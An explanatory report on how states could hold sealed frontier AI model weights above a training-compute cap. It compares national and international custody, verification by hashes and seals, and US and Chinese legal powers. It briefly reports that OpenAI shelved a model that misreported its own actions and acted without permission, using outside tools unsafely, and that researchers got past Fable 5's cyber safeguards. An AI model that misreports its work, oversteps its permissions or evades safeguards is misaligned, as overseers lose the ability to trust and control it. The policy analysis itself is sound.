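# National or international custody of frontier AI weights kept above a training cap

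## What would be held, and who could hold it

Several researchers have proposed that states agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Some frontier models (the most capable of their time) would already be above such a cap. If states kept those models in custody instead of destroying them, someone would have to hold the weights, and the choice of holder would affect who could use, steal or withhold them. No treaty has settled this question. The evidence comes from three proposals, one US government action in 2026, and older arrangements for keeping things that rivals fear or want: smallpox virus, nuclear fuel, central-bank gold and a government's data.

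### Weights, training compute and a cap

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to any input. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants states to halt the development of superhuman AI. In training, a developer starts with more or less random weights, and an automated process repeatedly adjusts them while the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data. Once training ends, the weights are an ordinary computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

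Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A cap limits the total for one model, and Scher and colleagues would set it at 10^24 FLOP. They measure chips against Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to reach the cap, sixteen would need two years, and a thousand would need twelve days. Real training runs get perhaps half the rated speed, so they would take longer. A cap looks enforceable because large training runs need many expensive chips, and inspectors can hope to find the buildings that house them.

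A cap on training does not affect models that already exist. Scher and colleagues name two that exceed their limit, DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at roughly 5 × 10^24, and describe such models as only slightly above it. States that adopt a cap can destroy the models above it, leave them in use, or seal them, which means storing the weights so that nobody can run or alter them without an agreed procedure.

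Destroying a model wastes the investment in it, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Leaving it in use preserves its benefits, but a limit on training comes too late if the model could do grave harm simply by running. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then also have to control the running of models, by more invasive means. Sealing a model keeps it out of use without destroying it, but someone could still take it.

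Sealing makes most sense if the cap is temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty whose signatories raise the limit in steps as they become satisfied that development can continue safely. A model above the cap might therefore fall below it some years later. A state that had sealed the model rather than destroying it could then retrieve it without paying to train it again.

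Openly released weights, such as those of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, cannot be placed in custody because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Custody could therefore cover only models whose developers have so far kept the weights private.

### National custody, international custody and divided keys

Under national custody, the developer or its home state would keep the sealed weights, and international inspectors would come to check them. A US model would stay in the United States and a Chinese one in China.

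Under international custody, the developer or its state hands the weights to an organisation that several states have created. The organisation has to keep them in a building in some country, within reach of that country's police, courts and army. It would therefore want a host-state agreement, a treaty with that country that fixes the organisation's rights there. The most valuable of those rights is immunity, which legally bars the host's courts and officials from searching, seizing or freezing the organisation's property. Immunity is only a legal promise, however, and if the host decided to break it, the building's physical security could not keep the host's soldiers out.

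Dividing control of the weights depends more on who holds the keys than on where the weights are stored. A custodian would normally encrypt the weights, making the file useless without a secret number called the decryption key. Cryptographers can split this key into shares that work only when an agreed number of holders combine them. Rival states could each hold a share, with the encrypted file stored in any or all of their territories. Finke describes a related idea for hardware, in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop the others' development by withholding its key. Finke considers this the favourable scenario, and assumes for the purposes of the paper that no such mechanism exists.

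These arrangements can overlap, because the party that stores the file need not be the one that can open it. An international body might hold the encrypted file while governments hold the key shares, or a developer might keep the file and give up the only key.

Finke argues that governments will prefer a treaty they could plausibly leave, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that they are more likely to violate a treaty that preserves too little of their sovereignty. This favours national custody over international custody. A government that doubts it will ever get its model back from an international vault may refuse to sign, or may sign and secretly keep a copy.

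National custody makes the treaty easier to join, but for the same reason it gives everyone else less warning when a member leaves. Finke recommends that a departing state give four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the remaining signatories need time to respond to a competitor's build-up. A state with a sealed model on its own soil has already done the training, so if it runs chips for permitted work, it could load the model soon after breaking the seal.

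### Why weights are unlike gold or uranium

Copying a computer file, such as a model's weights, leaves the original unchanged, so no measurement of the original can reveal that a copy exists. Physical material is easier to track because taking it leaves a shortfall. If a thief takes a gold bar from a vault, a count will show that it is missing. Uranium is harder to track than gold, since it passes through powders, liquids and spent fuel, and every measurement carries some error, but inspectors can still look for a shortfall.

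Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the time doubles to about 27 minutes.

A custodian can slow the theft of weights over a network. If every connection out of the vault were limited to 1 megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave, which might give guards time to notice. Having no outside connection would be safer still, because a thief would need to get to the storage itself, although a terabyte drive is small enough to carry in a pocket.

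The copy is of little use without chips to run it on, but running it takes far fewer chips than training does. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring begins with clusters larger than sixteen H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. The trillion-parameter model in the example takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the working data of a model in use. A cluster of this size would need two years or more to train a model up to the cap, but it could load a stolen one the same day. It would serve few users at a time, but that could be enough for a government that wants the model for one laboratory.

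An inspector can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, to check that the custodian still holds the same weights that were deposited. In practice, any change to the file, even to a single weight, gives a different hash, so the weights are unchanged if the hash matches the one recorded at the time of deposit. A match does not rule out copies elsewhere. The hash also does not help much in a search for those copies, because someone can change a copy's hash by altering one number, without any noticeable effect on the model.

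Seals, cameras and access logs do better, since they can provide evidence that nobody has touched the storage since the deposit, but they don't cover anything that happened earlier. By then a developer may have had the weights on many servers, along with backups and saved versions from earlier stages of training. When it hands over a drive and declares that everything else is gone, a rival can verify the drive but has to take the declaration on trust. The best remaining check is probably on the chips. If inspectors watch every large cluster, a secret copy is harder to use at scale, even if they never find the file. This is only a partial remedy, as the sixteen-chip example shows.

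A thief who copies an encrypted model gains nothing without the key. The custodian therefore has to guard the key instead of a terabyte of weights, but the key is much easier to copy. A common type is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, short enough to write on a card. If the key is split among several holders, no single holder has anything worth stealing. This protection lasts until the holders combine their shares to run the model, which puts the unencrypted weights in a machine where the people who control it may be able to copy them. Splitting the key also does nothing about unencrypted copies that the developer kept before the weights were sealed.

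### Four questions for any custodian

The differences between files and metal suggest what to ask of any arrangement for holding weights.

- Who can copy them? The depositor could have done so before handing them over, and afterwards so can anyone who gets at both the file and the key. An arrangement may restrict later copying very well and leave the earlier kind untouched.
- Who can seize them? Soldiers can take a building, and a court can order a company to surrender its property. Seizure is at least visible, and if the depositor really has given up every other copy, it also deprives the depositor of the model. Seizing an encrypted file without the key achieves only that.
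- What can a rival verify? The answer might be that the file is intact, that nobody has opened the vault, or that no unauthorised cluster is running the model. An inspector may have good evidence for one of these and none for the others.
- Who may lawfully give the custodian orders? Suppose a court in the host state instructs the staff to hand over the weights and the treaty's governing council forbids it. The staff need to know beforehand which instruction binds them, and so do the states that deposited models.

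Solving one custody problem can worsen another. Keeping the weights in a single well-guarded vault reduces the number of people who can copy them, but it gives a hostile government a single site to seize. Spreading encrypted copies among several countries makes seizure less useful, but it gives inspectors more sites to watch.

### The default today: developers keep their own

Without a treaty, a developer that does not publish its weights keeps them and decides for itself whether to release, store, retrain or delete them. OpenAI, for example, had planned to launch its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It dropped the release because its own researchers raised safety concerns in testing, according to a Reuters story of 28 September, which CNA carried as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The original Wall Street Journal report, which Mint republished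 as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model completed difficult tasks more capably than its predecessors, but that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the base model, which is what a developer has after the long first stage of training, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves with users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says only that OpenAI hopes to.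 OpenAI intends to find the cause of the bad behaviour and train for better behaviour. It seems to be betting that it can correct the faults without training a new base model.

A developer may still hold a model it never released, and the base model may be the part most worth sealing, because its owner can train it into something new. If negotiators sealed only the finished products they had heard of, a developer could hand over GPT-6.1 Astra and keep developing the base model it was built on. OpenAI keeps its base model for further training, so that model is not sealed in any sense that would satisfy a treaty.

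The four questions have short answers for OpenAI. The company can copy the weights as often as it likes. As an American firm, it is within reach of American courts and agencies. Rivals can verify almost nothing, and what they know about the model's fate comes from the press. OpenAI's managers give the orders, subject to US law. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, petitioned a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, but granting the petition would not settle who keeps the existing weights. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI later launched GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Astra may or may not descend from the base model that OpenAI kept in September, and a foreign government would have to rely on OpenAI's word or its own spies to find out.

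## A draft US-China agreement that leaves models where they are

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 would let a foreign government send inspectors to a developer such as OpenAI, mainly to monitor chips. None of its fifteen articles requires anyone to list, seal or store the weights of a model that already exists. But the draft does provide most of what that work would need, including registers, cameras, resident inspectors and a technical staff. These provisions are enough to work out a fairly detailed version of national custody and see where it would fail.

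### Three thresholds and a council of two

The draft sorts training runs by size. A developer needs no permission for runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in about a week. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and the cap of 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance and give the technical staff supervised access to its code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, although the technical staff may exempt purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

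A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. They concluded that nobody could stop people from using those models, but that governments could stop people from making large changes to them. For DeepSeek-R1, the limit would allow further training equal to about 2.5 per cent of its original training computation. The limit applies to each run, so a developer could attempt several in succession, but every run above 10^22 FLOP would need separate approval from the inspectors.

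Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general whom the Council appoints, and either Council member can veto the body's decisions. Neither government could outvote the other on a sealed model, but a disagreement could leave any question about that model unsettled.

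### What would happen to existing models

The draft agreement would change very little for models above the training cap. In their notes on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues list running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of chips. Large data centres would have inspectors but would stay where they are and remain privately owned. A developer could keep a model above the cap on its own servers and continue selling access to it.

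The draft regulates chips far more strictly than models. Each state has 120 days to find every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. In the same period it must give the technical body a register of those chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and then update it every 90 days. The draft requires no such register of models. A state that withdraws from the agreement has to give up its large clusters, but no clause covers its model files.

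Two articles come closer to addressing custody. Article IV lets the technical body ask for copies of a model during and after a training run that it monitors, and Article XIII lets its staff test models that developers have trained within the limits. Both deal with training under the agreement, so neither covers a finished model that its owner has put into storage.

Negotiators who wanted to extend these powers to older models would face a conflict between Articles XIII and X. Under Article XIII, governments do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Under Article X, the technical body must pass all information relevant to compliance to both the United States and China, unfiltered. An annex on custody would have to explicitly exempt weights from that duty. Otherwise, if a developer deposited a model with the technical body, its main rival might have a claim to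 a copy.

The draft leaves existing models where they are because its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much, so on their view it made sense to concentrate on preventing new ones. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains that the institute chose to control AI mainly through hardware because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

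### Adding a vault to the draft

Under national custody, each state would first have 120 days, as with the chip register, to declare every model above the cap that its developers hold privately. For each model, it would list the files, including the base model, the finished versions, the saved stages of training and the backups, and say where each one is. Inspectors could compare this list with chip purchases and electricity use. If a company ran 20,000 chips for three months and declared no model from that period, they could ask it to explain why.

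Next, the inspectors would record a hash to identify each file. They would go to the developer's site and run an agreed hashing program on a machine that both sides had examined. Hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes if the storage delivers a gigabyte a second. A common kind of hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so a developer can safely let a foreign inspector leave with one. The rules would still need a small exception, because the draft forbids inspectors to remove any data from a training facility.

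However, the hash would not show what the file is. A developer could present a weaker model, or a terabyte of random numbers, and still get a valid hash. Before recording the hash, inspectors would therefore want to see the model run and compare its answers with those that outsiders had collected while it was on sale. For a model that never went on sale, they would have to rely on the developer's training records. They might ask the developer to repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it led from one saved version of the model to the next. Scher and colleagues already provide for a similar check in data centres, where inspectors could have the owner's declared computations rerun to see whether the declarations are true.

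The developer would then encrypt the file in front of the inspectors, who would take a second hash of the encrypted version so they could check it later without anyone unlocking it. The encrypted drives would go into a room with no outside connection, with seals on the racks and cameras on the doors. Under national custody, the developer or its government would probably keep the key as well, so the seals could reveal that someone had opened the racks but could not prevent it.

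Such equipment is already widely used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The IAEA's standard is that equipment should reliably show that someone has tampered with it, even if it cannot stop them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recommends the same standard for AI hardware, and a vault on a rival's territory could hardly meet a stricter one.

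Some openings would be legitimate. Drives wear out, so the custodian would have to move the weights to new ones every few years. Inspectors from both sides could watch the transfer, check the hash of the new copy, and see the old drive destroyed. The draft's procedure for retired chips, with an approved method, supervision and a certificate of destruction, would also work for the old drives. The custodian would log each opening, with the time, the reason and the names of everyone in the room.

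After that, the inspectors would return at intervals, sometimes unannounced, to examine the seals, review the camera recordings and log, and hash the encrypted file again. If everything matched, a rival would have good evidence that the deposited file was still there, unaltered, and that nobody had opened the vault. How quickly the rival learned of a breach would depend mostly on the cameras. Live video could reveal one within minutes, but if the recordings were checked only at inspections 90 days apart, a state could run the model for most of that time before anyone noticed.

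### The copy that nobody declared

This evidence covers only one file in one room, from the day of the deposit onwards. It does not rule out a copy made earlier, which may already be in a ministry safe. Undeclared vials of smallpox virus raise the same difficulty, though model weights are easier to store because a drive doesn't need a freezer.

Inspectors can confirm that a particular machine no longer holds the weights by having the developer fill all of its storage with fresh random data and then read the data back. If every bit returns, the machine had no room left for the weights. Given enough time, inspectors could do this to each server that once held the model. But they could only test machines they knew about, and a government that wanted to hide a copy would keep it on some other machine.

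To look elsewhere, inspectors would need what arms-control treaties call a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. The draft allows up to twenty a year in each country, but the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so either country could block a search of its own territory. The inspected country also has a say in who the inspectors are.

Once the Council had called an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to open the site. That delay may be acceptable for chips, because nobody can quietly remove 10,000 of them in a day, and officials from other member states may search people and vehicles as they leave. But model weights are files, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer a terabyte out of the site in about 13 minutes.

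Whistleblowers may be a better way to find hidden copies than searches. Scher and colleagues would ban retaliation against them, void any confidentiality contract that prevented them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. They expect even a carefully divided secret project to involve many people, any of whom might talk. That is plausible for a training project with a large data centre, but an official and one or two engineers might be enough to hide a drive containing the weights. Whistleblowers would probably be most useful when developers declare their copies, since staff know which backups existed and might notice one missing from the list.

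### Watching the chips instead

If inspectors cannot find every copy, they can try to detect anyone running one. They would already be on site in declared data centres, where the draft would let them block large-scale training by requiring slower cables between chips. Today's methods of training large models need very fast connections, but a finished model can run on much slower ones. This helps enforce the cap, but a retained model taken from its vault would work over the slower cables just like a permitted one.

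Software that recognises training has the same limitation. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The data centres' owners were cooperating, however, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who disguises the work. Even a perfect detector of training would not show which finished model was running. To find that out, inspectors would need the owner to declare the model behind each job, then rerun a sample of jobs on the declared model and compare the outputs.

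Scher and colleagues think this kind of check is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new model, and they are unsure how hard it would be. They accept that models that are dangerous when used would still need it, but they designed the draft for the easier case, in which no such models exist yet. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that negotiators should recheck whether that assumption holds for recent models.

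Small clusters are a bigger problem, because sixteen H100s can hold the one-terabyte example model and still stay outside monitored facilities. At two bytes per parameter, the same model would need two terabytes and would not fit. The limit covers memory as well as speed, so an owner could not get around it by using slow chips with unusually large memories.

Engineers can shrink a model, though, by storing each weight less precisely, usually at some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues mention that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents, which have 640 gigabytes of memory. Hardware within that limit could hold the 500-gigabyte version but not the one-terabyte version.

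A government could also set up many small clusters. Copies of a model can serve different users without being connected, so a hundred buildings with sixteen chips each could run a hundred copies. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $50 million. The draft forbids states from splitting up a large cluster to escape monitoring, but inspectors would have to find the pieces before they could prove that a state had done this.

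Clusters of sixteen H100s would be hard to find. Each draws about 11 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as sixteen American homes by the draft's comparison, and satellites are no help at that scale. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips, and they allow two years for registering the smallest clusters the rules cover. They estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of sixteen.

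Better chips might eventually close part of this gap. For example, a meter built into the chip could count its operations and stop it when a licence runs out. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. This is too slow for models that states might want to seal now, and the older chips would still exist.

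Chip monitoring therefore protects against some harms better than others. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing the data centre if a model is dangerous only when thousands of copies work at once, as they might in automated AI research. Monitoring large clusters gives little protection if one copy could help a single laboratory design a weapon.

### Reporting to two agencies

Under national custody, a government could interfere with even an honest custodian's reports to the other members. It might alter an access log before passing it on, or order the custodian to leave something out. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a reporting system that could make such interference harder. His custodians hold AI chips rather than weights, and he introduces their duties in stages.

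At first, each custodian reports the total computation on its hardware to a US agency. The United States and China then negotiate an agreement with any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing, and create an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Custodians then report their figures to both their home country's agency and an office of the international one. In the last stage, the hardware sends its figures directly to that office as well as to the custodian. Aguirre notes that chips can sign messages with a secret key that can't be accessed from outside. If they sign their usage reports, the international office can tell whether anyone has altered the figures on the way.

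The same arrangement would work for a vault. Door sensors and storage machines could sign each entry in the access log and send it to the home agency and the international body at the same time. If the state later deleted the record of an opening from its own log, that log would no longer match the international body's copy. If the state cut the line instead, the signal would stop, and the international body would have reason to send someone to check.

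Aguirre also limits how fast models can run, which the MIRI draft does not. No model could run faster than 10^20 operations a second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, and any cluster capable of 10^18 would need regular permission from a remote supervisor. A cluster of sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, roughly a sixtieth of the level that requires permission. The rule could restrain a company that runs a retained model for millions of customers, but it would not catch a government running a hidden copy on a small cluster.

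His training cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. No model had reached that level when he published the proposal in March 2025, so states that adopted it then would have had no weights to put into custody. The number of models that would need custody therefore depends heavily on where negotiators set the cap and how long they wait.

### How far the two governments have got

In any realistic sequence, the United States and China would admit inspectors to each other's data centres only at a late stage. Scher and colleagues sketch a four-stage path that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and some voluntary sharing of information. In the second stage, senior officials set up secure channels, and each country makes a confidential yearly disclosure of the purpose, capabilities and hardware of its most consequential AI systems, but not their weights or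 algorithms. The two countries test verification methods only in the third stage, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth.

In September 2026 the two governments took an early step. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November, when China was due to host the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen.

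An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and officials who use it may come to trust one another's reports, but each government still decides what to send through it. The vault would require an American inspector to be present in a Chinese data centre, and a Chinese inspector in an American one, while a developer decrypted and ran its most valuable file.

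## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A vault on American or Chinese soil would be subject to that country's law as well as to the treaty. Inspectors could watch for a developer breaking the seal, but the developer's own government might order it to do so. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can make a developer comply, when it restricted a model already on sale and the company switched the model off worldwide the same night.

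### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing.

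The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

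The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix its faults. It later reported that eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's findings. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*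 (2026), the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It complied with the order but objected that the order did not meet this standard.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, including large companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, which still applied to everyone else. Fable remained unavailable, although it was the same model with more safeguards, so the government was in effect deciding who could use the model rather than assessing its weights.

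Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both products on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. It restored Mythos only to the approved American organisations and continued to discuss with officials who else should have access. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government expanded access to important new models before their release.

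OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, without any published order. On 26 June it limited access to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to, according to a Reuters report on Hiru News.

### What the government held, and what other governments lacked

The government does not appear to have taken the weights. Customers used Fable over the internet, and Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a model offered this way never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic's account of the talks covers tests, filters and future access, but not a handover of the weights. The US National Security Agency had reportedly gained access to Mythos for testing, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. But an agency can test a model without having a copy of it, so this does not establish that the NSA had the weights.

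Allied governments could do little except complain. Semafor reported that European officials and others were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. It also reported that US officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the shutdown had also hurt network defenders. A later industry plan proposed a US-backed body to test models before release. TechCentral, a South African news site, found nothing in the plan that would give African governments a say or remove Washington's power to issue another such order.

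A country with no frontier developer would be in a similar position under national custody. It might have a right to see the inspectors' reports, but a few states would hold all the retained models and could decide among themselves when to reopen them.

### Forbidding export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second comes from the department's export regulations, which let officials inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular item if they see an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get it. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without a public rulemaking.

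On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether his department had followed the consultation and notice procedure in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required. He added that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026).

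Lawyers doubted that the order was valid, because a person who questions a model receives its answers but never the model itself. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, a technology is not released merely because someone could obtain it. Legion LegalTech sued over the order on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026), but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

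These doubts mostly do not apply to sealed weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export control, since they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put certain weights on the control list, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule, but an "is informed" letter can cover items that are not on the list. If a US developer agreed to ship its unencrypted weights to an international vault in another country, the Commerce Department could stop the shipment with a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

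The export regulations, however, exempt unclassified technology that is encrypted to a high standard from sender to recipient, provided that nobody deliberately stores it in Russia, China or certain other countries. A properly encrypted copy could go to a vault in Switzerland, for example, without counting as an export. Giving a foreigner the key would count as an export if the sender knew that doing so would release the technology.

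The same rules affect inspections inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Chinese inspector who left with only a hash would probably receive nothing that the rules protect. An inspector with administrative control of the machine holding the unencrypted file might need a licence, which the US government could refuse.

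### Compelling access: the Pentagon's threat

Four months before the Fable order, another department, the Department of Defense, had considered forcing Anthropic to supply its technology. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting as saying that officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk if he refused.

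The administration threatened to use the Act but never issued an order, so no judge had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to hand over a model. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea and chosen a supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban instead. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court in mid-June.

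The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein describes its powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and often does. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president thinks necessary. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the 1950s, and its limits are uncertain.

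Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, so much depends on whether the government is asking for something the company already makes. The Pentagon could have argued that Claude without contractual restrictions was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could have answered that it sold no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government here, but that the government would have a weaker case if it demanded retraining, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

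A sealed model fits neither description well. The developer could say that it no longer supplies the model to anyone, and the government could reply that the file is finished and only needs to be unlocked. A company would find it hard to wait for a court to settle the point, because refusing an order under the Act can be a crime. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary halt, which might take days, while copying a terabyte takes minutes.

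The Act could also support a treaty. The Biden administration issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and weights. President Trump rescinded the order, but a later president could use the same power to compile the register of models that national custody would require.

Congress had extended the Defense Production Act only through September 2026. It evidently remained in use after that, because Trump invoked part of it on 22 October to support oil production (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

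### Taking possession

The Act gives weaker support for seizing the weights outright. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to seize a developer's drives would need to find that authority in another statute or ask Congress for a new one.

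The Constitution would not prevent Congress from granting the power to seize model weights. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation.

Whether the government must pay depends partly on what it does with the property. During the Second World War it ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would work elsewhere, and the Supreme Court later held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. When it took over coal mines to avert a strike, it had to compensate an owner. The Fable order looks more like the closure of the gold mines, so Anthropic would probably have struggled to win compensation for its 18 days of lost sales.

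Copying the weights would be closer to a taking, even if the developer kept the original. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property whose value depends on excluding others. But it also held that an owner who can sue for compensation normally cannot get an injunction against a taking authorised by law. The compensation might be low, since a model that nobody may run earns nothing. Compensating the developer also would not help a rival state that had relied on the seal.

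### The same powers in Chinese law

Chinese statutes give the state broader versions of these powers. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technologies and services that bear on national security, along with related technical data. Officials can ban an export or put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years. They can also notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may endanger national security. This notice closely resembles an "is informed" letter. Because the law explicitly covers services, officials might find it easier to apply to remote use of a model.

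To obtain a copy, Chinese authorities could use the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires them to cooperate when police or state-security officers need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The officers must first get approval, but the state itself runs the approval process. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include weights.

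China's National Defence Law allows the state to requisition or expropriate equipment, premises and other property when defence mobilisation requires it, with fair and reasonable compensation for direct losses. A storage drive holding model weights is also property, though the law's drafters probably had lorries and warehouses in mind. A Chinese developer would also be less likely than an American one to delay such an order in court, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

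### A lawful breach of the seal

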